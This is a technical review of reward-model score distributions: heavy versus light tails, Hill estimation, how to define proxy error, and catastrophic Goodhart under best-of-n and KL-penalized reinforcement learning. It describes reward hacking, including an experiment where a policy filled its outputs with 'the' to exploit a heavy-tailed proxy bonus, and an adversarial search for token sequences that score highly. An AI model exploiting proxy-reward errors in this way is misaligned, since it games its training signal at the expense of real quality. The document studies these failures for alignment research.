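In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) plotted pooled scores for RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models. They expected reward models trained as classifiers to produce scores close to a unit Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), but most did not.

The pooled histogram is unlikely to be Gaussian because the benchmark mixes different subjects and two deliberately different levels of quality. Its four main sections contain 2,985 prompts, each with one good response and one bad one. The responses include correct and faulty code, refusals of dangerous requests, and ordinary chat. Two responses per prompt are too few to show whether the scores for any single prompt are Gaussian.

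Newer pooled scores can be even further from Gaussian. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to grade the HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5. The most probable grade was 5 for 55% to 77% of the responses.

Pooling can produce a misleading shape even when every prompt has perfectly Gaussian scores. Suppose half the scores come from a prompt with standard deviation 1 and half from a prompt with standard deviation 3, both with mean 0. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average fourth power of the deviations is 3σ⁴, so the pooled average is 3(1 + 81)/2 = 123. The excess kurtosis is

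123/5² − 3 = 1.92.

Scores more than 4 pooled standard deviations above the pooled mean are about 23 times as common as a single Gaussian would predict. Nearly all of them come from the second prompt, where the same cutoff is only 3 of that prompt's standard deviations above its own mean.

If the scores for each prompt are Gaussian with the same mean but the variance σ² differs between prompts, the pooled scores have positive excess kurtosis, equal to 3 times the variance of σ² divided by the square of its mean. Pooling two such prompts cannot create a heavy tail in the strict sense, because the wider Gaussian dominates far enough out, but pooling many can. For example, if the variances follow an inverse-gamma distribution, the pooled scores follow Student's t-distribution, which has a power-law tail. With 3 degrees of freedom, the probability of a score above x is proportional to 1/x³ for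 large x. A tail test on these scores would correctly detect a heavy tail, but the tail would come from differences between prompts and not from the scores for any one prompt.

Differences between means have the opposite effect on kurtosis. Two equally common Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means −3 and 3 have a pooled excess kurtosis of −1.62. The two effects can cancel. If the prompt with standard deviation 1 has a mean of −2.21 and the prompt with standard deviation 3 has a mean of 2.21, the pooled excess kurtosis is zero. The pooled skewness is 0.85, although both prompts have symmetric scores.

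Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant tail is that of the scores within each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean before pooling removes the differences in mean but not the differences in spread, as the first example shows. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes those too, but only works with many responses per prompt. When the mean and standard deviation come from the same n scores, no standardized score can exceed (n − 1)/√n. The limit is 0.71 for the two responses per prompt in HelpSteer2, 1.5 for the four in HelpSteer, and 5.5 for the 32 that Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled. Standardized scores from two or four responses per prompt therefore give almost no information about tails, however many prompts there are.

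### Different scores for equally good responses

Viswanathan and colleagues apply their formula to the case where several responses are equally good. They assume that quality comes in whole-number steps and that the noise is uniform between −s_x/2 and s_x/2. This noise can never make a worse response outscore a better one. But if two responses are equally good, the probability that their scores differ by more than a tenth of a step is 0.9², or 81%. A reward model can therefore rank every better response above every worse one and still strongly favor some equally good responses over others.

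Researchers tested whether four reward models give equal scores to equally good responses, using the Ties section of RewardBench 2, which has questions with several correct answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than about a tenth of the prompt's spread. The models put correct answers above wrong ones by more than that margin in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equal scores to equally good responses in only 35% to 45%. These figures treat all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, so some of the score differences that look like noise could be real differences in quality.

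For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win, so a wrong answer outscored a right one. The noise here is therefore larger than the uniform version of the formula allows. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyze Gaussian noise, which permits such mistakes.

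This is evidence for the noise term, but not for the offset or the scale, which the rescaling removed. The paper's practical method does not estimate them either. It scores each response several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, then groups responses whose scores are probably within a fixed distance of each other. The distance is the same for every prompt but varies between reward models, from 0.08 for ArmoRM to 10 for the Skywork models. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant noise across quality levels probably fails in practice.

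They also trained a language model on the grouped scores. It outperformed one trained on the raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and there was no clear difference in the other 14. This suggests that small score differences often hurt training more than they help, although grouping can also discard real differences.

### Spread within a prompt and reinforcement learning

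Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the model has little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the mean reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the within-prompt variance of the proxy score, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing v by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10.

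The experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five proxy rewards were trained on different data, and a sixth was made by compressing the gold reward's score differences without changing the order of the responses. After scaling, the average variance was between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five trained proxies and 0.11 for the compressed one. After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with improvement in the proxy reward and 0.83 with improvement in the gold reward. With so few reward models, these correlations are only rough estimates.

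The compressed proxy ranked every pair of responses correctly, but it raised the gold reward more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. It would have been ideal for best-of-n, where only the order of the responses matters.

More variance is not always better. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, and it produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance helps training when it separates responses of different quality, but that variance between equally good responses gives the language model something irrelevant to optimize.

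These experiments compare reward models, but the same mechanism applies to prompts. If a prompt's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the ideal policy for a KL penalty of strength β diverges from the base policy by σ²/(2β²) nats on that prompt. With β = 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats for a prompt with standard deviation 1 and 4.5 nats for one with standard deviation 3. Best-of-n produces the same divergence on both prompts for a given n. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect under either method.

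Some training algorithms remove the differences in scale between prompts. Standard GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. But this also magnifies noise. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by 0.1 makes that noise as influential as real differences in quality on another prompt.

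### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

Scores also shift when a reward model receives text unlike its training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested an extreme case by pairing HelpSteer2 responses with unrelated prompts. The six reward models' average scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Swapping one unrelated prompt for another changed the score about as much as swapping the response did. Rewording the original prompt without changing the task accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores.

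When single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts were split by length, 17 reward models and judges scored responses to the longer half 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations lower on average, while the average human rating was almost the same for both halves. The difference could be an offset that depends on prompt length, or the models could be penalizing failures on long prompts that the human raters missed.

The spread of scores within a prompt can also change when a reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. Razin and colleagues trained one proxy only on responses from language models other than the one they were going to optimize, and another only on responses from that model. On that model's responses, the first proxy had an average within-prompt variance of 0.31 and ranked 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 0.63 and 66% for the second. On responses from other models, the first proxy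 was more accurate, at 76% compared with 63%.

Such shifts make it risky to reuse a score threshold on a different dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of responses in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. Better responses in HelpSteer2 could explain some of the increase. However, the proportion of kept responses that people had rated below 2 also rose for every reward model, so a given score did not guarantee the same quality in both datasets.

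## The upper tail of reward scores

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favor the highest-scoring responses, so the few responses in the upper tail have a disproportionate effect on the results. Two score distributions can look the same for 99% of responses and still lead to very different results under optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that these results depend largely on whether the tail is heavy or light.

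### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

Their main theorem is that any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean can be altered to raise its mean above any target, while keeping the KL divergence from the original as small as you like.

The proof constructs this distribution by raising the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scaling down the probability of all other scores. Scores above t then contribute at least t × c/t = c to the mean, however high t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

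Here is the construction with c = 10 for a heavy tail and for an exponential one:

| P(U > x) | Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Gain in mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^−x | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^−x | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward falls almost to zero with the heavy tail but stays at about 1 nat per point with the exponential tail.

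The same construction works for a language model because the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, and its divergence from the base policy then equals the divergence between the two score distributions.

If the gold reward V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its mean only slightly. The mean proxy reward U can therefore rise without limit while the mean of V barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result does not assume that the error X is independent of V.

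The proof for light tails uses the fact that, for a given divergence, the mean score is highest when each response's probability is multiplied by e^(λU), where U is the response's score and λ is a constant. With a light tail, this mean is finite if λ is small enough. For scores with the tail e^−x, the mean can rise by at most 0.15 points at a divergence of 0.01 nats and by at most 2.15 points at 1 nat.

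The heavy-tail theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow during training, which might let gold reward grow too. But under a heavy tail, the average of the ideal policy's weights, e^(U/β), is infinite for every penalty strength β, so no best policy exists and training with a KL penalty has no well-defined target.

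Some developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a target, which also limits the gold reward if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues argue that, at a fixed divergence, a policy that occasionally exploits a huge error can gain more proxy reward from a more extreme exploit than from improving its other responses.

Researchers deliberately produced catastrophic Goodhart by training a 1-billion-parameter language model. A reward model's score served as the gold reward, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed 1 billion, and the responses filled up with "the". This shows that ordinary training can find policies with this failure, but the researchers added the heavy tail themselves.

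Capping the scores would have prevented this, but a cap can also discard real differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Trading profits are heavy-tailed, and capped rewards would give the agent no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### When gold reward keeps growing

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, another of their theorems states that the gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The reason is easiest to see from the ideal policy's weights. Since U = V + X,

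e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β).

When V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore improves the gold reward exactly as if it were optimizing V directly with the same β. If V is standard normal, its mean becomes 1/β.

The theorem as stated covers every light tail, but the argument fails for exponential ones. Suppose the gold reward V is standard normal and the error X has the tail e^−x. The average of e^(X/β) is then infinite when β ≤ 1. As β approaches 1 from above, the mean proxy reward grows without limit, but the mean gold reward never exceeds 1. For the gold reward to keep growing, the error's tail must be lighter than every exponential, as a Gaussian's is.

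Kwa and colleagues also analyze a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses with proxy scores above a threshold t. The result depends on how much quality helps a response pass. Compare responses with V = 2 and V = 0:

| Tail of the error X | Threshold t | How many times likelier the better response is to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 100 | 1.06 |
| e^−x | any t above 2 | 7.4 |
| Standard normal | 10 | about 80 million |

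With a heavy-tailed error, the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Nearly every response that passes has a very large error, and its quality has little effect on whether it passes, so the mean gold reward returns to the base policy's average. The formal result requires the error X to meet a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, and the quality V to have a sufficiently lighter tail. With Gaussian error, the ratio grows without limit, so raising the threshold continues to select better responses.

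Heavy-tailed error can make gold reward fall at practical sample sizes, even when the error accounts for little of the variance. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with the standard deviation of the error set to half that of quality. Gold reward rose throughout when the error was Gaussian. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of six settings the fall began at an n of around 100 or 1,000.

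### How the Hill estimator works

The Hill estimator measures how heavy a tail is, assuming that it follows a power law. It has four steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Choose how many of the top scores to use, k, and take the next score down as the threshold.
3. Divide each of the k top scores by the threshold and take the logarithm.
4. Average the k logarithms.

For example, if the top three scores are 6, 5 and 4 and the next is 3, the ratios are 2, 1.67 and 1.33. Their logarithms are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.29, so the estimate is 0.50.

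If the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^−a, the logarithms have an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. An estimated mean of 0.50 therefore suggests a = 2, and a larger estimate means a heavier tail.

The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of top scores used, so with 100 scores it is about 10% of the estimate. Increasing k reduces this error but eventually includes ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. Researchers therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level.

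The estimator returns a positive number even when there is no power law. A standard normal sample gives about 0.21 when k covers the top 5% of scores, 0.13 at the top 1%, and 0.06 at the top 0.01%. The estimate falls toward zero as k covers less of the tail, but so slowly that a single value of 0.13 cannot distinguish a Gaussian from a power law with an exponent of 7.7.

The other limit is that adding a constant to every score changes the estimate, because the ratios change. These are the estimates from the top 1% of Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1:

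| Mean score | Hill estimate |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

All three distributions have the same shape. Yet a Hill estimate of 0.62, taken at face value, suggests a tail so heavy that the variance is infinite. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a Hill estimate from raw scores depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the estimate.

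A related method avoids the problem by subtracting the threshold instead of dividing by it. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes this method and argues that even its estimates are unreliable without checks on how well the distribution fits and whether they stay stable as the threshold changes.

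### Random tokens, chatbot text and a search for high scores

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat, each starting from five random tokens.

For random tokens, the OpenAssistant model's scores were close to Gaussian, while Starling's had a slight right skew and a longer upper tail than a Gaussian. An outlier in Starling's Q–Q plot against an exponential distribution could indicate a heavy tail. Its Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues consider this case ambiguous. An estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence for a power law, since Gaussian scores centered on zero give about the same value at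 the top 5%.

The scores for Llama's text had a left skew and an approximately Gaussian upper tail. In the Q–Q plot against an exponential distribution, the points curved downward, which means the upper tail was lighter than exponential. The Hill estimate never leveled off. Kwa and colleagues give this result more weight than the result for random tokens because a chatbot is a more realistic base policy.

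This sample pools sequences with different random beginnings, so the probability of a very high score is the average of the probabilities for all the beginnings. A heavy tail for a common type of beginning would therefore show up in the pooled scores, but one confined to a few rare beginnings might not.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search that repeatedly altered token sequences to raise their Starling scores. The highest score was 2.2377, for a sequence that Llama would almost never produce (its log-probability was about −1,340).

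They then considered a policy that returns this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but this product is 0.019. Adding the two scores instead of subtracting them gives the printed result. Perhaps Llama's average score was −0.3329 and the minus sign was lost.

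Either gain is tiny for such a large divergence. Keeping only the top 1.6 responses in a million also produces a divergence of 13.35 nats, but it would raise the average of a Gaussian score by nearly 5 standard deviations. A single sequence this improbable would have to score about 1,300 points above average to raise the average reward by one point with a divergence of 1 nat.

The search is therefore good evidence against one way of exploiting Starling, but it covered only a small part of the possible sequences. The calculation also counts only one sequence. If many similar sequences score equally well, their combined probability is higher, so the divergence needed to reach them is lower.

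### Gaussian fits to the top fifth

More recently, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found upper tails close to Gaussian even when the rest of the distribution was irregular. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, they took two partial answers to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with a Skywork reward model.

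They compared the scores with a Gaussian in Q–Q plots, first using all the scores and then only the top 20%. They measured the fit with R², the share of variation that a straight line explains:

| | R², all scores | R², top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First partial answer | 0.9851 | 0.9957 |
| Second partial answer | 0.9707 | 0.9989 |

R² is always high in a Q–Q plot because both sets of values are sorted. In a large sample, scores with an exponential tail would still have an R² of about 0.98 when plotted against the top fifth of a Gaussian. The measured R² values are higher, which suggests that these tails are closer to Gaussian than to exponential. Li and colleagues did not fit an exponential or any other alternative distribution.

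They also plotted scores for nine more partial answers to randomly chosen AIME problems. The bodies of these distributions were often skewed or had several humps, but judged by eye, the fitted Gaussians matched the top 20% of scores in all nine.

A Gaussian upper tail is compatible with the left skew that Aouad and colleagues found for single prompts. The Gaussian that fits the tail can have a different mean and standard deviation from the whole distribution. If it has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its top fifth has a mean of μ + 1.40σ and a standard deviation of 0.47σ. So if the top fifth of a prompt's scores has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.4, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of about 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.86. A cluster of failed responses could lower the overall mean to 0 without changing this fit.

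These distributions all come from one small language model, one reward model and one type of problem. They also describe completions of a fixed beginning, whereas ordinary best-of-n samples the beginning as well. Pooling scores from beginnings with different spreads can make the tail heavier than a Gaussian's over the observed range, as pooling scores from different prompts can.

Formal tests of such fits are rarer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model, but tested fitted distributions on only one combination of dataset and model.

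### A different meaning of "heavy"

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails ranging from light to heavy across prompts. It uses "light" and "heavy" differently from the other papers, which is why its results appear to contradict theirs.

In one model of the upper tail, the proxy score is rescaled so that its maximum is 1, and the probability that a response scores within g of that maximum is assumed to be about g^(1/κ). When κ is 0.1, only about one response in a thousand scores within 0.5 of the maximum, and when κ is 2, about one in ten scores within 0.01 of it.

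Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many responses score near the maximum. By Kwa and colleagues' definition, a score with a maximum of 1 cannot have a heavy upper tail at any value of κ.

The paper sometimes describes heavy tails as a sign of "substantial headroom for exploration", which is inconsistent with this formula. The formula implies an average gap of 1/(1 + κ), so a large κ leaves little room for improvement. With κ = 9, the average score is already 0.9.

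Hsu and colleagues estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to the reciprocal of the gap, using the top √N of N scores. For example, if the top three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the next is 0.6, their gaps from 1 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimate is the average of log(0.4/0.1), log(0.4/0.2) and log(0.4/0.3), which is 0.79.

Estimates of κ varied widely across 500 prompts from the AlpacaFarm set of general instructions. A version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 1,024 responses to each prompt, and a reward model based on Llama 3.2 scored them. Each estimate used the top 32 scores, so its standard error is about 18% of its value if the assumed formula is right.

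That variation may have little to do with the shape of the tail, because the estimate depends on the value chosen as the maximum score, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural maximum. For the top 32 of 1,024 standard normal scores, κ is about 0.05 if the maximum is set to 10 and about 0.14 if it is set to 5. In this experiment, the method treats a tail as light if κ is well below 0.1 and heavy if κ is well above it.

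A single maximum for all prompts would have a similar effect. Prompts with higher average scores would have smaller gaps and larger estimates, even if every prompt's scores were Gaussian with the same spread.

Hsu and colleagues use κ to decide how strongly to favor high scores. Their method weights responses almost exponentially by score when κ is small and almost linearly when κ is large. They tested it with three language models and four reward models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and AlpacaFarm. At large n, best-of-n often lost gold reward, while their method generally lost less. It also reached higher gold rewards than linear weighting, which stopped improving early.

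This is evidence that a compromise between the two kinds of weighting can work well. The paper does not compare the method with a fixed compromise that ignores κ, so it does not show that the tail estimates caused the improvement. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 responses and that distributions with several peaks can distort them.

### Putting the measurements together

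| Study | What was scored | Sample | Part of the distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Random tokens | 30,000 sequences for each of two reward models | All scores, and the upper half for Starling | Near Gaussian for one reward model, ambiguous for the other |
| Kwa and colleagues | Text from Llama 2 | 16,000 sequences, pooled | All scores and the upper tail | Lighter than exponential |
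| Li and colleagues | Completions of partial answers | 5,000 for each of two partial answers | Top 20% | Close to Gaussian |
| Hsu and colleagues | Responses to general instructions | 1,024 for each of 500 prompts | Top 3%, measured from a maximum | Number of responses near the maximum varies by prompt |

None of these results shows that reward scores for text written by a language model have a heavy upper tail in the sense relevant to the theorems. The only doubtful case is Starling's scores on random tokens, which a chatbot almost never produces. A reward model's training data also contain nothing like them, so how it scores them is weak evidence of how it scores ordinary responses.

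The top fifth of a Gaussian begins only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so most of the 1,000 scores in each of Li and colleagues' fits are not extreme. The highest Gaussian score is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean in a sample of 5,000, about 4 in a sample of 16,000, and about 4.3 in a sample of 60,000. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 responses, so a fit to 5,000 scores has to be extrapolated to describe selection that strict.

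### From the tail of the scores to the tail of the error

These studies measured the proxy score U, whereas the concern is about the error X. If X is independent of the gold reward V, a simple inequality connects the two tails. Whenever V is at least v and X is greater than t − v, their sum U is greater than t. Therefore

P(U > t) ≥ P(V ≥ v) × P(X > t − v).

If v is the median of V and equals 0, at least half the responses have V ≥ 0, so errors above a given threshold can be at most twice as common as scores above it. For example, if 1 response in 10,000 scores above 4, at most 2 in 10,000 have an error above 4. If the probability of a high score falls exponentially or faster, so does the probability of a large positive error.

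This supports Kwa and colleagues' inference that light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors, as long as independence holds. The argument covers only the upper tail of the error X, where the proxy overrates responses. To limit how far the proxy underrates them, the same argument would have to be made for the lower tail of the score U.

A heavy upper tail in U could come from V alone, if a few responses really are far better than the rest, so it doesn't imply that the errors are heavy-tailed.

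Without independence, light-tailed scores can hide heavy-tailed errors, but only in one way. Since X = U − V, an error greater than s requires either a score above s/2 or a gold reward below −s/2. So

P(X > s) ≤ P(U > s/2) + P(V < −s/2).

If U has a light upper tail, then X can have a heavy upper tail only if V has a heavy lower tail. That is, some responses would have to be disastrously bad without getting correspondingly low proxy scores. Suppose a reward model gives fluent medical answers scores of about 2, and a few of those answers contain mistakes so dangerous that their true quality is −1,000. X is then about 1,002 for those few answers, but the histogram of U doesn't look unusual.

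Whether X can have a heavy upper tail when U has a light one depends on how the gold reward V measures disasters. If V is a correctness check, it is never below 0, so X never exceeds U. A light upper tail in U then guarantees a light upper tail in X, without any assumption about independence. A scale based on real harm might have no lower limit.

Optimization does not specifically select for these disastrous responses, because their proxy scores are ordinary, but it can still make them more common if they resemble the responses that score well.

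### Responses too rare to sample

A sample of n responses gives little information about types of response much rarer than 1 in n. If a type has probability p, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^n. With 16,000 responses, there is a 5% chance of missing a type that makes up 1 response in 5,300, and a 98% chance of missing one that makes up 1 in a million.

Such rare responses can matter a great deal under a KL penalty. Suppose scores are standard normal except that one response in a million scores 1,000. Raising the probability of those responses to 1% adds about 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If all the scores were standard normal, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4 points. Yet a sample of 16,000 responses would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

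The consequences depend on how many responses the optimization samples. Best-of-100 would select one of these responses on only 1 prompt in 10,000. A training run that samples several million responses would probably include some of them and start to make them more common.

The automated search by Kwa and colleagues covers some of what random sampling misses, but it found sequences the language model would practically never write. A wide range of responses falls between these extremes, too rare to appear in a sample of 16,000 but common enough for training to find. Researchers could look for them by scoring the responses a policy produces during training, since optimization makes high-scoring responses more frequent.

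## Measuring the error between proxy and gold reward

To measure the error X directly, researchers need a proxy score and a gold reward for the same responses. They also need a common scale, because two separately trained reward models do not share a zero point or a unit. If a response has a proxy score of 3 and a gold reward of 2, the proxy does not necessarily overrate it by 1, just as 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature even though the numbers differ by 48.

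When comparing responses to one prompt, we can easily remove any constant offset between the proxy and gold scores by subtracting each score's mean over those responses. Choosing a common unit is harder, because reasonable choices give different values for the error.

### Three errors from the same scores

Suppose that, for one prompt, U and V both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If they are jointly Gaussian, the proxy ranks 70% of response pairs correctly.

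The simplest way to measure the error is to standardize both scores and subtract the gold reward from the proxy score. Both are already standardized here, so X = U − V. This error has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 and a covariance with V of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so its correlation with V is −0.4/√0.8 = −0.45. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the error's correlation with V is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is negative for every imperfect proxy. Proxy scores are usually less extreme than gold rewards for the best and worst responses, so subtraction makes the best look underrated and the worst look overrated.

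Another procedure is to regress the proxy score U on the gold reward V. The slope is 0.6, and because the line is fitted by least squares, the residual U − 0.6V is uncorrelated with V. Dividing the residual by 0.6 puts the error in the gold reward's units.

Regressing V on U instead gives the line that best predicts the gold reward from the proxy score. The slope is again 0.6, but now the rescaled proxy is 0.6U, and the error is uncorrelated with U.

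| Procedure | Error X | Standard deviation of X | Correlation with V | Correlation with U | X when U = V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract standardized scores | U − V | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Regress U on V | U/0.6 − V | 1.33 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Regress V on U | 0.6U − V | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.40 |

The last column describes a single response. Depending on the procedure, the proxy rates it correctly, overrates it or underrates it, so some of the dependence between error and quality comes from the choice of scale. But changing the unit cannot remove all of this dependence if U is a nonlinear function of V or if the error's variance changes with V.

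The choice of unit can also change the error's shape. Suppose U = 0.6V + 0.8Z, where Z is independent Gaussian noise and V has a skewness of −0.75, like the most skewed prompt that Aouad and colleagues examined. The error has zero skewness if we regress U on V, but a skewness of 0.38 if we regress V on U. The second error contains a negative multiple of V, so the gold reward's left skew becomes a right skew in the error.

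The choice of scale doesn't affect which responses best-of-n selects. With jointly Gaussian scores, best-of-100 reaches an average gold reward of 1.50 on all three scales. But the proxy appears to overestimate gold reward by 1.00 with standardized scores, by 2.67 after regressing U on V, and not at all after regressing V on U.

Aouad and colleagues plot best-of-n results after dividing the gold reward by a fixed standard deviation and each proxy reward by its own standard deviation over all the test responses. On this scale, a gap between the proxy and gold curves is normal for an imperfect proxy and is not in itself evidence of overoptimization.

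The scale of the proxy reward U matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the ideal policy's gain in gold reward V equals the covariance, under the base policy, between V and the ratio of e^(U/β) to its average. The gain can therefore be calculated without computing any error. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, optimizing U raises the gold reward by 0.6, compared with 1 for U/0.6 and 0.36 for 0.6U. Rescaling β along with the proxy would make the three results the same.

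Some definitions of error assume that the proxy and gold rewards are on the same scale. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) counts any difference between the two as an error. By this definition, a proxy that adds 1 to every gold reward is wrong about every response, even though it gives the same expected policy-gradient update as the gold reward.

Ranks avoid the need for a common unit. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) replace each proxy score with its quantile and study the gold reward at each quantile, as Gui and colleagues do with the rank calibration curve. But subtracting one percentile from another would bring back the original problem. A response at the 99th percentile of gold reward can be overrated by at most 1 percentile point but underrated by up to 99. Percentile errors also have no long tails, whatever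 the distribution of the original scores.

### Classical and Berkson error

The usual additive assumption is U = V + X, with X independent of V. Statisticians call this classical error. For example, the readings of a bathroom scale with random noise scatter around the person's true weight.

In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value V scatters around the recorded value U, so V = U + e, with e independent of U. For example, if a building's thermostat is set to 20 °C, the actual room temperatures vary around 20 °C. The error X, defined as proxy minus gold, equals −e.

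With classical error, the proxy score U varies more than the gold reward V, and the highest scores are overestimates on average. With Berkson error, V varies more than U, and the average gold reward at each proxy score equals that score. For example, responses with a score of 3 have an average gold reward of 3. The average gold reward from best-of-n therefore matches the proxy's prediction for every n.

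The errors of a well-calibrated predictor resemble Berkson error because they average zero at each score. For example, among answers given a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% are correct. Calibration is a weaker condition, though, because the spread of the errors can still change with the score. When the gold reward is 0 or 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 at a predicted probability of 50%, but only about 0.1 at 99%.

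A calibrated predictor's error can be strongly correlated with quality. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Correct answers then have an average prediction of 2/3 and an average error of −1/3, while wrong answers have an average error of +1/3. The correlation between error and quality is −0.82.

Aouad and colleagues use a predictor of this kind in their theory. Their proxy score for a response is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons in the training data. They show that the average proxy reward then equals the average gold reward under any policy that chooses responses using only those comparisons and the set of responses that suit the prompt. Such a policy has no other information about quality, so it cannot favor overrated responses on average, even under very strong optimization.

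This guarantee requires the right prior distribution of gold rewards, and it holds on average over possible datasets. Ordinary training does not ensure either condition. The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed could not have happened if their proxies had been calibrated at every score.

The same Gaussian data can fit both the classical and the Berkson description. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, dividing the proxy by 0.6 gives classical error, and multiplying it by 0.6 gives Berkson error. The data can't determine which description is right unless something else fixes the unit. With other distributions, often neither description is exact.

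### Errors in the gold reward

The gold reward also has errors. If it exceeds true quality by G, the proxy reward minus the gold reward equals the proxy's real error minus G. The consequences depend on where the gold reward comes from.

A larger reward model used as the gold model can score millions of responses and always gives the same score to the same text. But any bias it shares with the proxy cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If both models give confident answers an extra point, the measured error is zero even though both are wrong. Christian and colleagues found that reward models appear to inherit biases from the pretrained language models they are built on, so a proxy and a gold model with the same base are particularly likely to share biases. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen, which reduces this risk but does not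 remove it.

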